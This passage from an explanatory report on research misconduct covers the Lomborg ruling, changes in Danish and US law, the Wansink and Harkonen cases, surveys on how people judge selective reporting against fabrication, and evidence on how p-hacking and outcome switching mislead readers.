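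In January 2003, the Danish Committees on Scientific Dishonesty ruled on complaints about Bjørn Lomborg's book. Members could not agree whether the book was science, and some thought it was a contribution to public debate that should not be held to scientific standards. Because of this disagreement, the committees ruled on the assumption that it was science (*Decision regarding complaints against Bjørn Lomborg*, 2003).

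On that assumption, they found the book so one-sided in its choice of data and arguments that, "objectively speaking", it was scientifically dishonest. But they did not find that Lomborg had misled readers deliberately or through gross negligence, so he was not formally guilty of dishonesty. They added that he had clearly acted against good scientific practice.

The committees cleared him of intent because he had written about an extraordinarily wide range of subjects without special expertise in them. This is a strange defence, because writing confidently on unfamiliar subjects could itself be careless, and because it gives more protection to an author who knows less. The committees did not explain why his lack of expertise counted against a finding of gross negligence rather than for one.

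The Danish Committees on Scientific Dishonesty had also done little to establish the facts for themselves. They relied mainly on the complaints and on four critics whom *Scientific American* had asked to review Bjørn Lomborg's book. Some members believed that appointing their own experts might reveal whether Lomborg had selected data to deceive, but the committees decided that new experts would add little.

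In their decision, the committees summarised the critics at length but did not go through the disputed passages to determine which were misleading. They said it was not their job to decide who was right in a scientific dispute. That is a reasonable limit on a disciplinary body, but it is hard to see how anyone could find a book systematically biased without deciding at least some of those disputes.

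### Why the ministry overturned the ruling

The ruling drew criticism at once. Claus Hagen Jensen, a professor of administrative law at Aalborg University, complained in *Times Higher Education* that the committees had given no grounds for it. Within a week, the science minister had asked officials to consider whether the committees' rules needed changing, according to the Danish Research Agency's *Working Group on Scientific Dishonesty* (2003).

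In December 2003 the science ministry invalidated the finding. The Office of Research Integrity's *Danish Committee Closes Controversial Case* (2004) lists several of the ministry's reasons: the committees had not adequately documented their conclusions, may have applied the standards of health research to social science, and had published the finding before hearing Lomborg's comments on it. The ministry did not assess whether Lomborg's book was accurate. In March 2004 the committees decided not to reopen the case.

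The National Academies were right to treat the case as a warning, at least about letting a panel condemn a long book without giving specific reasons. The case is weaker evidence that panels can never judge misleading reports, because these committees chose an unusually difficult target and did not commission the evidence that might have helped. A single trial with a registered main outcome would be much easier to judge.

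Other Danish cases suggest that intent was the more persistent difficulty. The Danish Committees on Scientific Dishonesty's *Annual Report 2002* (2003) covers 14 cases. In two of them, the researchers' actions met the criteria for dishonesty, but the committees found no evidence of intent or gross negligence. According to their *Annual Report 2003* (2004), the committees considered 19 cases the following year, including some they dismissed, and found one researcher dishonest, who then asked them to reopen the case.

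In the Lomborg decision, the committees wrote that it was dishonest for researchers to select data that support a hypothesis and leave out the rest, if they did so intentionally or through gross negligence. But the committees' cases very seldom produced documentation of either, and they warned that researchers can also favour such data subconsciously. Denmark had decided that misleading selection was serious enough to count as dishonesty, so the difficulty of proving it better explains the shortage of findings.

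### Danish law today

Denmark initially kept a broad definition of scientific dishonesty after the Lomborg case. Under a law revised in 2008, the term still included any "other serious violation of good scientific practice", according to the Danish Committees on Scientific Dishonesty's *Guidelines on Good Scientific Practice* (2009). This wording resembles the old American catch-all clause. The accompanying *Executive order for the DCSD* required the violation to be wilful or grossly negligent.

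The larger change came after an expert committee reviewed the system in 2016 and recommended a definition of misconduct more like the American one. Parliament adopted such a definition in a law that took effect on 1 July 2017. The new Danish Board on Research Misconduct replaced the old committees and handles only fabrication, falsification and plagiarism. Falsification still includes leaving out data or results in a way that makes the research misleading.

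Danish universities and other research institutions are now legally required to deal with questionable practices themselves and to publish their procedures, according to ENRIO's *The Danish parliament has passed a new Research Misconduct Act*. The *Danish Code of Conduct* gives them guidance but is not legally binding.

| Rule | Misleading omission of results | Misleading interpretation of results reported in full |
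|---|---|---|
| Danish order, 1998 | Dishonesty | Dishonesty, if deliberate or grossly negligent |
| US federal policy, 2000 | Falsification | Not covered |
| Danish law, 2017 | Falsification | Left to institutions |
| European Code, 2023 | Falsification, if unjustified | At most an unacceptable practice |
| UKRI policy, current | Misrepresentation | Misrepresentation, if knowing, reckless or grossly negligent |

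One aim of the 2017 law was to divide responsibility more clearly between the national board and the institutions. That aim fits either explanation for the narrow definition. A government might leave lesser offences to employers, as it sends minor crimes to lower courts, or it might think a researcher's own institution is better placed to judge a technical argument about statistics. The law came 14 years after the Lomborg ruling, so his case is unlikely to have been the only cause.

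### American findings that involved omitted data

The Office of Research Integrity has used the part of the federal definition of research misconduct that covers omitted data. In 2015 it announced its finding that David Anderson, a former graduate student at the University of Oregon, had knowingly falsified data in four articles by removing outliers or replacing them with average values so that the results matched his predictions.

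Removing outliers after seeing the data is a standard method of p-hacking, and many researchers would call it questionable if a survey described it. In Anderson's case, it contributed to a federal finding of misconduct, although he had also replaced some values, which is a plainer kind of falsification. An investigator with the original measurements can repeat an analysis like his with the outliers restored and see how the results change.

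In 2018 the office made a finding against Colleen Skau, a former postdoctoral researcher at the National Institutes of Health. The University of Arkansas for Medical Sciences' *ORI* (2018) reported that she had falsified, fabricated or otherwise skewed data in dozens of instances across two articles on mouse cells and the spread of cancer. Some of this was selective reporting, in which she wrongly included or omitted data. Because the finding also involved fabrication, it is impossible to tell whether the office would have pursued the omissions alone.

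Both researchers had tampered with the data behind a particular result. Neither misconduct finding was for running a dozen honest analyses and publishing the best one.

### Cornell's finding against Brian Wansink

Brian Wansink, who ran a well-known laboratory at Cornell University that studied eating habits, supplied much of the evidence against himself. In 2016 he wrote a blog post praising a visiting researcher for her hard work. He had given her data from a study of an Italian restaurant's buffet, in which some diners paid half as much as others. The study had not found the effect he was looking for, but he told her that there must be something worth salvaging, and the data eventually led to four articles.

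Wansink meant the post as career advice, but other scientists recognised it as a description of p-hacking. Tim van der Zee, Jordan Anaya and Nicholas Brown examined the four articles and found about 150 inconsistencies in the numbers. In 2018 *BuzzFeed News* published emails from the laboratory. In one, Wansink suggested looking for relationships within many groups of diners, such as men, women, people eating alone and people who ordered alcohol.

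In September 2018 Cornell announced that a faculty committee had found Wansink guilty of academic misconduct. The university cited misreporting of research data, "problematic statistical techniques", failure to document and preserve results properly, and inappropriate authorship. Cornell removed him from teaching and research, and he resigned, effective the following June. Wansink admitted to mistakes but denied fraud and intentional misreporting.

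Cornell University named poor statistical methods among its grounds for finding that Brian Wansink had committed misconduct. It had much better evidence than usual because he had described his approach in public and discussed it in writing with his colleagues.

The finding doesn't show that p-hacking alone would have counted as misconduct, because Cornell listed it with misreported data and missing records and did not say how much each contributed. Wansink's emails suggest that he saw nothing wrong with his methods, since he recommended them openly. If so, his case was a poor test of how a university would treat someone who used the same methods knowing they were misleading.

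### *United States v. Harkonen*

The closest real case to the "promising" write-up ended in the criminal conviction of W. Scott Harkonen. He was chief executive of InterMune, which sold the drug Actimmune. InterMune tested it in a trial of 330 people with idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal scarring of the lungs. In August 2002 the company learned that the trial had failed on its main outcome, which combined survival with disease progression. Fewer patients died on the drug than on the placebo, but that difference was not statistically significant either (p = 0.08).

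InterMune's staff then grouped patients by how ill they had been at the start. Among those with mild to moderate disease, the difference in deaths gave p = 0.004. Nobody had planned this comparison before the trial, so it was much weaker evidence than a p-value that low would normally provide.

Harkonen approved a press release with a headline announcing that the trial demonstrated a survival benefit. The text below it claimed that the drug reduced deaths by 70% in patients with mild to moderate disease. The release mentioned that the main outcome was not statistically significant, but not that the company had chosen the successful subgroup after seeing the results.

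Prosecutors charged Harkonen with wire fraud, which means using electronic communications in a scheme to obtain money or property by deception. They argued that the press release's conclusions were misleading and that Harkonen knew it. They did not need to show that any number in the release was false. In 2009 a jury convicted him of wire fraud but acquitted him of a separate charge about the drug's labelling. The judge sentenced him to three years' probation, with six months of home confinement, and fined him $20,000.

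Harkonen appealed, arguing that the release expressed a scientific opinion and that the government should not prosecute one side of a genuine debate. Misconduct rules protect differences of opinion in a similar way. The Ninth Circuit federal appeals court upheld the conviction in 2013, ruling that the constitutional right to free speech does not protect fraud and that the jury had enough evidence of it. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

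The evidence about Harkonen's state of mind was unusually strong. People who worked on the trial testified that the press release misrepresented its results. The jury heard that Harkonen had kept the company's clinical staff from seeing the release before publication, and that he had talked about slicing the data until he got the results he wanted. Before the release went out, Food and Drug Administration officials had told the company that the trial was not enough to win approval for this use. The trial's written plan made it easy to show that the subgroup was an afterthought.

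When prosecutors had evidence like the hypothetical email in which an author admits to using "promising" to hide a failed outcome, they brought criminal charges over a misleading conclusion and persuaded a jury beyond reasonable doubt. That standard is far stricter than the one universities use for misconduct.

Harkonen was a company executive with a drug to sell, and the fraud statute protects people from losing money or property through deception. A university scientist who exaggerates a result to get into a better journal may be harder to prosecute under such a law. The case also did not settle whether the Office of Research Integrity would have called his press release falsification. The undisclosed choice of subgroup might count as a misleading omission, but the optimistic headline alone would not.

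In January 2021 President Trump granted Harkonen a full pardon. The White House announcement made the offence sound minor by describing it as a misleading caption in a press release. The light sentence could also suggest that the judge thought the offence less serious than other frauds. The pardon and the light sentence give the moral explanation some support, but they concern how much punishment Harkonen deserved, and neither undid the jury's finding that he had intended to deceive.

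### The cases that leave no record

Wansink and Harkonen became well known partly because there was so much evidence against them, so it is risky to conclude from their cases that authorities usually act when they can prove a report is misleading. A university that ignored an equally incriminating email would probably leave no public trace. Audits of published trials find far more outcome switching than one would expect from the few researchers punished for misleading readers.

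Authorities also fail to punish conduct that everyone agrees is serious. Bishop compared British universities' statements with comments on PubPeer, a website where readers point out problems in published articles. In 2023, 49 comments on articles with a lead author in the UK described fabricated or falsified data, mostly manipulated images. Four universities had senior researchers with several problematic articles, but none of these universities had upheld a misconduct allegation against them. PubPeer comments are not proof, but universities should find visible problems with data easier to investigate than spin.

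In 2018 a UK parliamentary committee reported in *Research integrity* that 51 British universities had conducted no misconduct investigations in 2015/16. Twenty said they had conducted none since the country's main agreement on research integrity was signed. Elizabeth Wager, an expert on publication ethics, told the committee that most research institutions should expect at least one investigation a year.

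Universities have reasons to avoid investigating any type of offence. An investigation is expensive, may embarrass the university and can lead to the loss of a successful researcher. Bishop recommends that employers not be left to handle serious allegations alone. This reluctance would protect people who invent data as well as those who spin their results, so it can't explain why the definition of misconduct treats them differently. But it makes the lack of punishment for spin weak evidence that universities consider spin harmless.

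Even when an institution acts, outsiders often cannot tell why. Cornell's public statement did not separate Wansink's statistical methods from his other failings, and the Office of Research Integrity's notices are usually brief and often record a settlement. The UK Committee on Research Integrity found that the vast majority of British statements don't describe the consequences of misconduct or how serious each case was. When a complaint about a misleading report fails, the public record rarely shows whether the panel thought the report was acceptable or could not prove its author's intent.

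## How wrong the public and researchers think these practices are

Surveys can test the moral explanation separately from the difficulty of proof, because researchers can tell respondents that a scientist hid unwelcome results and ask only how bad that was. If respondents still judge selective reporting more leniently than fabrication, difficulty of proof is unlikely to explain the difference.

### What the American public would punish

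Justin Pickett and Sean Patrick Roche, of the University at Albany's School of Criminal Justice, asked Americans about both offences in *Questionable, Objectionable or Criminal?* (2018). They ran a survey experiment with 821 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and then surveyed a representative sample of 964 adults.

In the online sample, 96% thought fabricating data was morally unacceptable and 71% thought the same of selective reporting, according to *What do participants think of our research practices?* (Bottesini, Rhemtulla and Vazire, 2022). More than 90% believed scientists caught fabricating or falsifying data should lose both their jobs and their government funding, while over 60% wanted dismissal, a funding ban or both for selective reporting. Most would make data fraud a crime. Well over a third would also criminalise selective reporting,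 according to *Study* (2017), a University at Albany press release.

These answers partly support the moral explanation, because respondents saw selective reporting as the lesser offence. But most would still have ended a scientist's career over it, which universities and funders seldom do. If the rules followed this sample's moral views, selective reporting would count as misconduct but carry a lighter penalty than fabrication.

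The figures for selective reporting come from the online sample, which was not nationally representative. The representative survey is more informative about fabrication. In that survey, 91% wanted fabrication to be a crime, and slightly over half of all respondents wanted offenders to go to prison. Pickett acknowledged in Retraction Watch's *Vast majority of Americans want to criminalize data fraud, says new study* that the survey's response rate was 29% or 2%, depending on the definition. He argued that a low response rate is a poor guide to whether a sample is biased.

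Pickett also accepted that different examples might have produced different answers. The examples came from several disciplines and did not mention who had paid for the research. Their wording matters especially for selective reporting, because readers may judge a scientist who left something out for convenience differently from one who wanted to hide a failure.

### Whether a stated motive changes the judgment

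Bottesini and colleagues asked 1,873 people who had just taken part in one of eight psychology studies how acceptable it would be for researchers to treat the participants' own data in various ways. To test the effect of wording, they described one practice to some participants only as not reporting every study the researchers had run, and to others as reporting only the studies that came out as predicted.

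Participants found selective reporting unacceptable in 66.8% of cases under the first description and 71.6% under the second, which spelled out how the researchers chose what to report. The figure for fraud was 81.3%. The second description therefore closed about a third of the gap between selective reporting and fraud, although the uncertainty ranges for the two descriptions overlap slightly.

Even the second description did not say that the researchers meant to mislead anyone. The fraud question, by contrast, described researchers changing data to get the results they had predicted and called this "scientific fraud". Some of the remaining gap may come from that label.

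About a third of the participants from Mechanical Turk were neutral or positive about fraud, so Bottesini and colleagues suspected that many had not taken the questions seriously. They repeated the analysis after removing another 336 people, including some who had given nearly the same answer to every question. They disclosed that they chose these exclusions after seeing the results, and published both sets of figures. After the exclusions, 94.4% of participants rejected fraud, 80.2% rejected selective reporting of studies and 79.0% rejected p-hacking.

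Counting how many people disapprove of each practice probably understates how much worse they consider fraud. Most people thought fraud, p-hacking, selective reporting and presenting an unexpected finding as a prediction were all wrong. But in two pilot studies, 81% and 93% of participants gave fraud the worst possible rating, while between 11% and 56% gave that rating to each of the other practices.

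### How researchers rank the same practices

Researchers make a similar distinction. *Research Integrity Among PhD Students at the Faculty of Medicine* compared students at universities in Sweden, Denmark and Norway. Between 88% and 92% said it was never appropriate to report data from an experiment nobody had conducted, and between 92% and 98% said the same about altering data to make an experiment look better. Only 65% to 80% said it was never appropriate to try different analyses until one gave a statistically significant result.

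That last question did not mention hiding the failed analyses. A student might reasonably think it acceptable to try several methods and report them all, so the answers may understate how many students object to p-hacking.

| Respondents | Reject fabrication or falsification | Reject selective reporting or p-hacking |
|---|---|---|
| US online sample | 96% | 71% |
| Psychology research participants | 81% | 68–69% |
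| The same participants after stricter exclusions | 94% | 79–80% |
| Scandinavian medical PhD students | 88–98% | 65–80% |

People who study research integrity rate some kinds of selective reporting closer to fabrication. Bouter, Tijdink and colleagues (2016), in *Ranking major and minor research misbehaviors*, surveyed people who had attended the World Conferences on Research Integrity. Each respondent scored 20 of 60 items on a scale from 1 to 5. Fabricating data ranked first for damage to the truth, with an average of 4.63, and concealing results that contradict one's earlier findings or convictions ranked fifth, with 4.04.

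Only 17% of those invited completed the survey by Bouter and colleagues. Respondents rated how much practices damage truth and trust between scientists, not how morally wrong they are. A careless mistake can do great damage without being very blameworthy. Choosing a clearly inadequate research design scored 4.18 for damage to truth, slightly more than concealing results, but many people who choose such designs are probably just incompetent.

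Plagiarism, or using other people's published words or ideas without credit, ranked 43rd of the 60 items for damage to the truth. Yet it is misconduct under US rules, while much selective reporting goes unpunished. The rules therefore can't simply reflect how badly a practice misleads readers. They may include plagiarism because it is unfair to other researchers, or because it is easier to prove.

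For the *FAIRS Delphi Survey* (2025), Bishop questioned research integrity officers and "sleuths", people who look for problems in published articles in their own time. The two groups disagreed about how common serious misconduct is and whether institutions respond adequately. But the survey was about fabrication and falsification, so it does not show whether either group thinks p-hacking or spin is as bad.

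The National Academies' 1992 panel excluded questionable practices from its definition of misconduct partly because researchers did not agree on how serious they were. Later surveys show wide agreement that selective reporting is wrong and that fabrication is worse, but far less agreement on how much worse.

### How many researchers admit to each practice

*Prevalence of questionable research practices, research misconduct and their potential explanatory factors* (Gopalakrishna, ter Riet and colleagues, 2022) reports answers from 6,813 researchers in all disciplines to the Dutch National Survey on Research Integrity, one of the largest surveys of its kind. It estimates that 4.3% had fabricated data at least once in the previous three years and that 4.2% had falsified research. Of those surveyed, 51.3% said they had frequently engaged in at least one of 11 questionable practices.

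Some of the 11 practices are less likely to mislead readers, such as supervising junior colleagues poorly (15.0%) and keeping inadequate notes (14.5%), so the figures don't establish that half of Dutch researchers regularly mislead their readers. As for the practices more likely to mislead, 17.5% of researchers frequently failed to submit valid negative studies for publication, 17.0% frequently said too little about a study's flaws, and 14.0% frequently cited sources selectively. Only 2.8% frequently left important details of a study out of their publications.

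The two sets of figures also use different thresholds. A single incident counted as fabrication or falsification, but a questionable practice counted only if the researcher rated its frequency 5 or higher on a scale from 1 ("never") to 7 ("always"). The figures for questionable practices would have been far higher if every incident had counted.

Gopalakrishna and colleagues used randomised response to ask about fabrication and falsification. *How Many Scientists Fabricate and Falsify Research?* describes a simple version with coins. Suppose 1,000 researchers each toss a coin in private. Those who get heads answer "yes" whatever they have done, and those who get tails answer truthfully. About 500 people will say "yes" because of the coin. If 520 people say "yes", about 20 of the 500 who got tails, or 4%, were admitting to the offence. Nobody can tell who those 20 are, because any "yes" may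 be due to the coin.

The method protects respondents but makes the estimate less precise. With 1,000 tosses, chance could easily produce 516 heads instead of 500, nearly doubling the apparent number of offenders, so researchers need a very large sample to measure a rare offence this way. Even with 6,813 people, the margin of error around the fabrication estimate ran from 2.9% to 5.7%.

Randomised response may not make people more honest, either. In *More is not always better*, Höglinger and Jann (2018) had more than 6,500 people play online dice games in which the researchers could identify cheats, then asked the players whether they had cheated. Two common versions of randomised response produced no fewer false answers than a direct question. The Dutch estimates could therefore be too low because some offenders lied. They could also be too high, because when an offence is rare, a few honest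 people who misunderstand the instructions can noticeably inflate the result.

Surveys that use other methods usually find less misconduct. *How do PhD candidates perceive good research practices* summarises three meta-analyses, which combine the results of many surveys. In these, 2% to 3% of researchers admitted to fabrication, falsification or plagiarism within three years, and 10% to 13% admitted to other questionable practices. When asked about colleagues, 14% to 30% reported misconduct and 29% to 40% reported questionable practices. People may be franker about others than about themselves, but several researchers can also report the same colleague.

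Psychologists have admitted to some questionable practices much more often than to falsifying data. In a survey of American psychologists published in 2012, 46% said they had reported only the studies that "worked", and 38% had decided whether to exclude data after checking how this would affect the results. Only 0.6% admitted to falsifying data. In *Questionable research practices among italian research psychologists*, Agnoli, Wicherts and colleagues (2017) repeated the survey in Italy and found that 88% admitted to at least one of the ten practices listed.

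Such figures combine people who did something once in a long career with those who do it constantly. Schneider, Allum and colleagues (2024), in *Is something rotten in the state of Denmark?*, surveyed 3,402 researchers in Denmark and 1,307 in four other countries. They found that many had used questionable practices, but not systematically. Occasional use affects much less of the published literature than systematic use would, though this doesn't change whether each incident was wrong.

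The American survey also indirectly suggests what researchers are ashamed of. Some respondents were told that more money would go to charity if they answered truthfully, and that a scoring system could assess this. In this group, 1.7% admitted falsifying data, compared with 0.6% of the others, while 50% admitted reporting only the studies that worked, compared with 46%. Few people in either group admitted falsification, so that difference could be due to chance. But if it was real, psychologists had been hiding falsification much more than selective reporting, which suggests that they thought it more shameful.

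### Whether familiarity makes a practice seem milder

Researchers tend to admit to the practices they consider least serious. Entradas, Feng and Carneiro e Sousa (2026), in *The ‘shades of grey’ in research integrity*, asked 1,573 researchers at Portuguese universities about 12 questionable practices. On average, they admitted to about four. How serious researchers considered the practices was a better predictor of how many they admitted to than age, seniority, field or number of publications.

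Researchers may avoid what they believe is wrong, or they may decide that something isn't wrong because they and their colleagues do it. They may also be less willing to admit to an offence they consider serious. Entradas and colleagues asked about behaviour and seriousness in the same questionnaire, so some people may have adjusted one answer to fit the other.

The American psychologists' answers suggest that people excuse themselves. Those who admitted to a practice rated whether it had been defensible, from 0 (no) to 2 (yes), and their ratings averaged 1.70. In a follow-up survey, psychologists rated all ten practices, whether or not they had used them, and the averages for branches of psychology ranged from 0.52 to 0.73. Falsification, one of the ten, lowered these averages, but even if everyone had rated it 0, the other nine would have averaged only about 0.6 to 0.8.

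Some of that difference may be fair. A researcher who measured the same thing in two ways and got the same answer can reasonably defend reporting only one. Other researchers offered worse excuses, such as that the article told a more coherent story without the measures that contradicted the hypothesis. Very few of those who admitted to falsifying data defended it. People who p-hack are therefore poor judges of how wrong it is, although they sometimes know of good reasons that an outsider would miss.

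Familiarity cannot fully explain why researchers view selective reporting more mildly than fabrication. The public also considers it less bad, though most people have never published a scientific article and have no habits of their own to defend. Being common does not exempt a practice from the misconduct rules either. The rules cover plagiarism, which Bouter and colleagues' respondents thought was among the more frequent offences.

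In *Questionable Research Practices*, Fanelli, Voodla and colleagues (2026) combined 20 surveys and found that researchers most often admitted to practices that involve leaving information out. They link this to experiments in which people judged lying by omission less harshly than outright lying. They also note that many of the most common practices are acceptable in some circumstances, or have no clear boundary between proper and improper use.

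Neither of these last two points applies well to someone who hides a failed main outcome to deceive. They may explain why people are lenient about a bare phrase such as "selective reporting", which covers both innocent and dishonest cases. But even when people know the motive, a dislike of outright lies could still lead them to judge a deliberate omission less harshly than an invented result.

There is much less evidence about spin. The closest item in Bouter and colleagues' list, changing a study's results or conclusions because of pressure from a sponsor, scored 4.35 for damage to the truth. Selectively deleting, modifying or inventing data after a first analysis scored 4.36. But the sponsor item covers altered results as well as altered conclusions, and it includes an obviously bad motive. In the Dutch survey, 4.0% of researchers said they frequently drew conclusions without sufficient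 support, which could mean spin or just poor reasoning.

*Scientific misconduct, questionable research practices, and research climate* (Nazarovets, 2026) reviewed 229 survey and interview studies and found that they concentrated on severe violations and captured routine practices poorly. A direct test of the moral explanation would show people the hypothetical "promising" write-up and its author's incriminating email, then ask whether the write-up was less wrong than inventing thirty patients.

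## How much p-hacking, selective reporting and spin mislead readers

Public and professional opinion is an imperfect guide to how much damage a practice does, because few survey respondents know how often p-hacking produces a false result or how much an optimistic conclusion sways a doctor. Researchers have measured some of these effects directly. If p-hacking, selective reporting and spin barely affected what readers believe, there would be a good case for treating them as less serious than fabrication, regardless of how easy they were to prove.

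Each practice needs a different kind of study. Discarded analyses seldom leave a trace in an article, so researchers study p-hacking with computer simulations in which they know no real effect exists. To measure selective reporting, they compare articles with trial protocols or with the files that companies sent to a regulator. To measure the influence of spin, they give similar readers different versions of the same abstract.

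### The chance of a false positive

Suppose a drug does nothing. A single test at the usual threshold still has a 5% chance of giving a significant result, which statisticians call a false positive, and a 95% chance of correctly finding nothing. If researchers run k independent tests, the chance that none is significant is 0.95 multiplied by itself k times. The chance of at least one false positive is therefore:

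1 − 0.95^k

When data contain no real effect, the chance of finding at least one significant result at the 5% threshold is about 10% with two independent tests, 23% with five and 40% with ten. With 14 tests, researchers are more likely than not to find one.

The formula assumes that the tests are independent, but outcomes measured on the same patients rarely are. Patients who happen to sleep better during a trial will probably also report less fatigue, so a fluke in one outcome tends to come with a fluke in the other. With correlated outcomes, there is still an average of one false positive for every 20 tests, but the false positives are concentrated in fewer trials. If ten outcomes were perfectly correlated, they would amount to a single test, and the chance of at least one false positive would fall to 5%. The secondary outcomes of a real drug trial are usually between these two extremes,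 so 40% is close to the upper limit for ten of them.

### Simulations of p-hacking

In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) showed how easily researchers can find evidence for something impossible. They had 20 undergraduates listen to either the Beatles song "When I'm Sixty-Four" or an instrumental track. After adjusting for the age of each student's father, they found that students who heard the Beatles song were nearly a year and a half younger, by date of birth, than those who heard the instrumental track (p = 0.040). The participants were real, the statistical methods were legitimate, and everything in the report was true. Simmons and colleagues got the result by exploiting ordinary choices about what to measure and how to analyse it.

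Many choices in data analysis have no single right answer. Simmons and colleagues looked at about 30 psychology articles that measured reaction times and found that the cut-off for discarding responses as "too fast" ranged from 100 to 300 milliseconds. A researcher could defend any of these cut-offs, including the one that happens to make the result significant.

Researchers simulated thousands of experiments comparing two groups of 20 people, with no real difference between the groups. Stefan and Schönbrodt extended the approach to 12 p-hacking strategies in *Big little lies*.

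| What the researcher tries | Chance of a false positive | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Two correlated outcomes and their average | 9.5% | Simmons and colleagues |
| Adding 10 people to each group if the first test fails | 7.7% | Simmons and colleagues |
| Analyses with and without gender | 11.7% | Simmons and colleagues |
| Three experimental conditions, with the option of dropping one | 12.6% | Simmons and colleagues |
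| All four of the above | 60.7% | Simmons and colleagues |
| Ten uncorrelated outcomes | About 40% | *Big little lies* |
| Twelve methods of removing outliers | Almost 30% | *Big little lies* |
| Logarithms and other transformations of the data | Over 25% | *Big little lies* |
| The whole sample, then two subgroups | Just over 10% | *Big little lies* |
| Different ways of dividing a scale into categories | About 10% | *Big little lies* |
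| Several standard tests of the same difference | About 7.5% | *Big little lies* |
| Rounding p-values just above 0.05 down to 0.05 | 5.1% to 6% | *Big little lies* |

The effects of the other five strategies in *Big little lies* depend heavily on the circumstances. Comparing several treatments with one control group and reporting the best result does less harm than choosing among outcomes, because every comparison reuses the same control patients. Adjusting for extra variables makes a large difference only if they are related to the outcome. Filling in missing data by whichever method gives the most favorable result matters mainly when a lot of data are missing. Dropping questions from a questionnaire does more harm with each question dropped.

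The remaining strategy is to keep checking the data and stop as soon as the result is significant. Simmons and colleagues simulated a researcher who starts with 10 people in each group and tests again after every addition, up to 50. This researcher gets a false positive 22% of the time. Many of their peers had believed the practice had only a trivial effect on false positives.

"P-hacking" covers acts that differ greatly in how much they mislead. Switching between two standard tests hardly matters, while combining a few common forms of p-hacking can make a false result more likely than a correct one. A misconduct rule that treated them all alike would be hard to justify. The simulated results also depend on how persistent the researcher is assumed to be. Stefan and Schönbrodt chose levels that seemed plausible for someone working by hand, and a researcher who automated the search could mislead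 readers much more.

The share of published findings that are false depends partly on how many of the tested ideas are true, so a 40% chance of a false positive does not mean that 40% of findings are false. Suppose researchers test 1,000 ideas, half of them true, and detect 80% of the true ones. Honest testing with a 5% false positive rate would give 400 correct positive results and 25 false ones, so about 6% of the positive results would be false. If everyone instead tested ten independent outcomes and reported whichever worked, the 500 false ideas would produce about 200 false positives. Even if p-hacking helped researchers detect every true idea, 200 of the 700 positive results, or 29%, would be false.

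### P-hacking in the published literature

Nobody knows how many analyses most researchers discard, so it is hard to apply simulation results to the real literature. Head, Holman and colleagues (2015), in *The Extent and Consequences of P-Hacking in Science*, used software to search published articles for statistical signs of p-hacking. They concluded that it was widespread, but that its effect seemed weak compared with the real effects under study and probably did not drastically change the conclusions of meta-analyses.

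This is the best evidence that p-hacking does limited damage, but such methods can miss a lot of p-hacking. Many of them look for a cluster of p-values just below 0.05. Stefan and Schönbrodt found that some p-hackers, such as those who run a batch of tests and report the smallest p-value, would leave no such cluster. A meta-analysis also protects readers only where there are many studies to combine, so it doesn't help someone reading the first article on a new treatment.

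Published findings may be exaggerated more often than they are false. Replication Index's *Estimating the False Discovery Risk of Psychology Science* (2022) reports clear evidence that selection for significance has inflated effect sizes in psychology, so readers cannot trust the reported sizes. With a stricter standard for significance, they could still have some confidence in the direction of an effect. For example, a reader might correctly learn that a therapy helps but greatly overestimate how much.

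These methods can detect p-hacking across a group of results but can't show that a particular study was p-hacked, so they would be of little use to a misconduct panel judging one article. Rounding p-values down is an exception, because anyone can recalculate a p-value from the other figures in the article. It is one of the easiest forms of p-hacking to prove, but also one of the least damaging. *Big little lies* cites a check of 2,470 p-values that authors had reported as exactly 0.05, and about two thirds were actually higher.

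### Comparing articles with protocols and regulators' files

In 2004 An-Wen Chan and colleagues published an audit of randomised trials in Denmark. On average, trials incompletely reported half of their efficacy outcomes and 65% of their harm outcomes, according to *Big little lies*. Authors may leave out details for lack of space rather than to mislead, but incomplete reporting was more common for harms, which patients and doctors would obviously want to know about.

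Researchers can measure the distortion more exactly for antidepressants by comparing the trial results that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) saw with those that doctors could read in journals. A company that wants the FDA to approve a drug must give it the results of all its later-stage trials, favourable or not.

In 2008, Erick Turner and colleagues compared the FDA's judgments of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants with the published versions. *Effectiveness of antidepressants* reports that the FDA judged 38 of the trials positive and that journals published all but one of these. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* reports that 23 of the 74 trials went unpublished, so 22 of those must have been among the 36 that the FDA had not judged positive. Some of the other 14 were published as if they had succeeded. Only 11% of the negative trials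 were published in a form that agreed with the FDA's conclusion.

The selection made every drug look more effective than it was. The effect calculated from the FDA's files was lower than the published effect by 10% (for fluoxetine, sold as Prozac) to 41% (for nefazodone).

Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, again compared journal reports with the FDA's verdicts, this time for 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. The journal reports matched the verdicts for all 15 positive trials and 7 of the 15 negative ones. For one drug, vilazodone, journals published both positive trials and none of the five negative ones.

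Turner and colleagues measured each drug's advantage over a placebo in standard deviations, which allows comparison between different scales. The newer drugs had an average advantage of 0.24 in the FDA's files and 0.29 in journals, so the published trials overstated the benefit by 0.05, or about a fifth. The overstatement had been twice as large for the older drugs, at 0.10 standard deviations.

The newer drugs beat placebo in the FDA's data, so the journals were right that the drugs helped. But the journals misled readers about how much they helped, which matters to a patient weighing a modest benefit against side effects.

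Reporting may have improved because journals began requiring trial registration in 2005 and a 2007 US law required companies to disclose more results. The newer trials were also about three times larger, which could have made them harder to leave unpublished. The comparison cannot separate the effects of these possible causes.

Hiding a whole trial also doesn't clearly fit the federal definition of falsification, because the company may have given the regulator an accurate record and published nothing that misrepresents the trial. But a doctor who reads only the successful trials is misled in much the same way as one who reads an article that leaves out the unfavourable outcomes.

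### Outcome switching and the COMPare letters

Trial registration makes outcome switching easier to document than most other forms of selective reporting. The review *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* cites a 2009 audit in which the main outcome differed between registration and publication in 46 of 147 trials (31%). A later audit of cancer trials found switching in 39 of 216 (18%).

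Outcome switching doesn't always favour the treatment. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) describe a 2015 review of 27 audits. In the eight audits that checked, switching helped researchers report a significant result in half the trials. The reviewers thought this was probably an underestimate, because they often could not see all the outcomes researchers had measured.

To find out what journals would do about undisclosed outcome switching, Goldacre and colleagues checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. All five journals endorsed CONSORT, a reporting standard that allows researchers to change their outcomes if they disclose and explain the change. Trial authors correctly reported 76% of the planned main outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They also added an average of 5.4 new outcomes per trial without disclosing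 that they were new.

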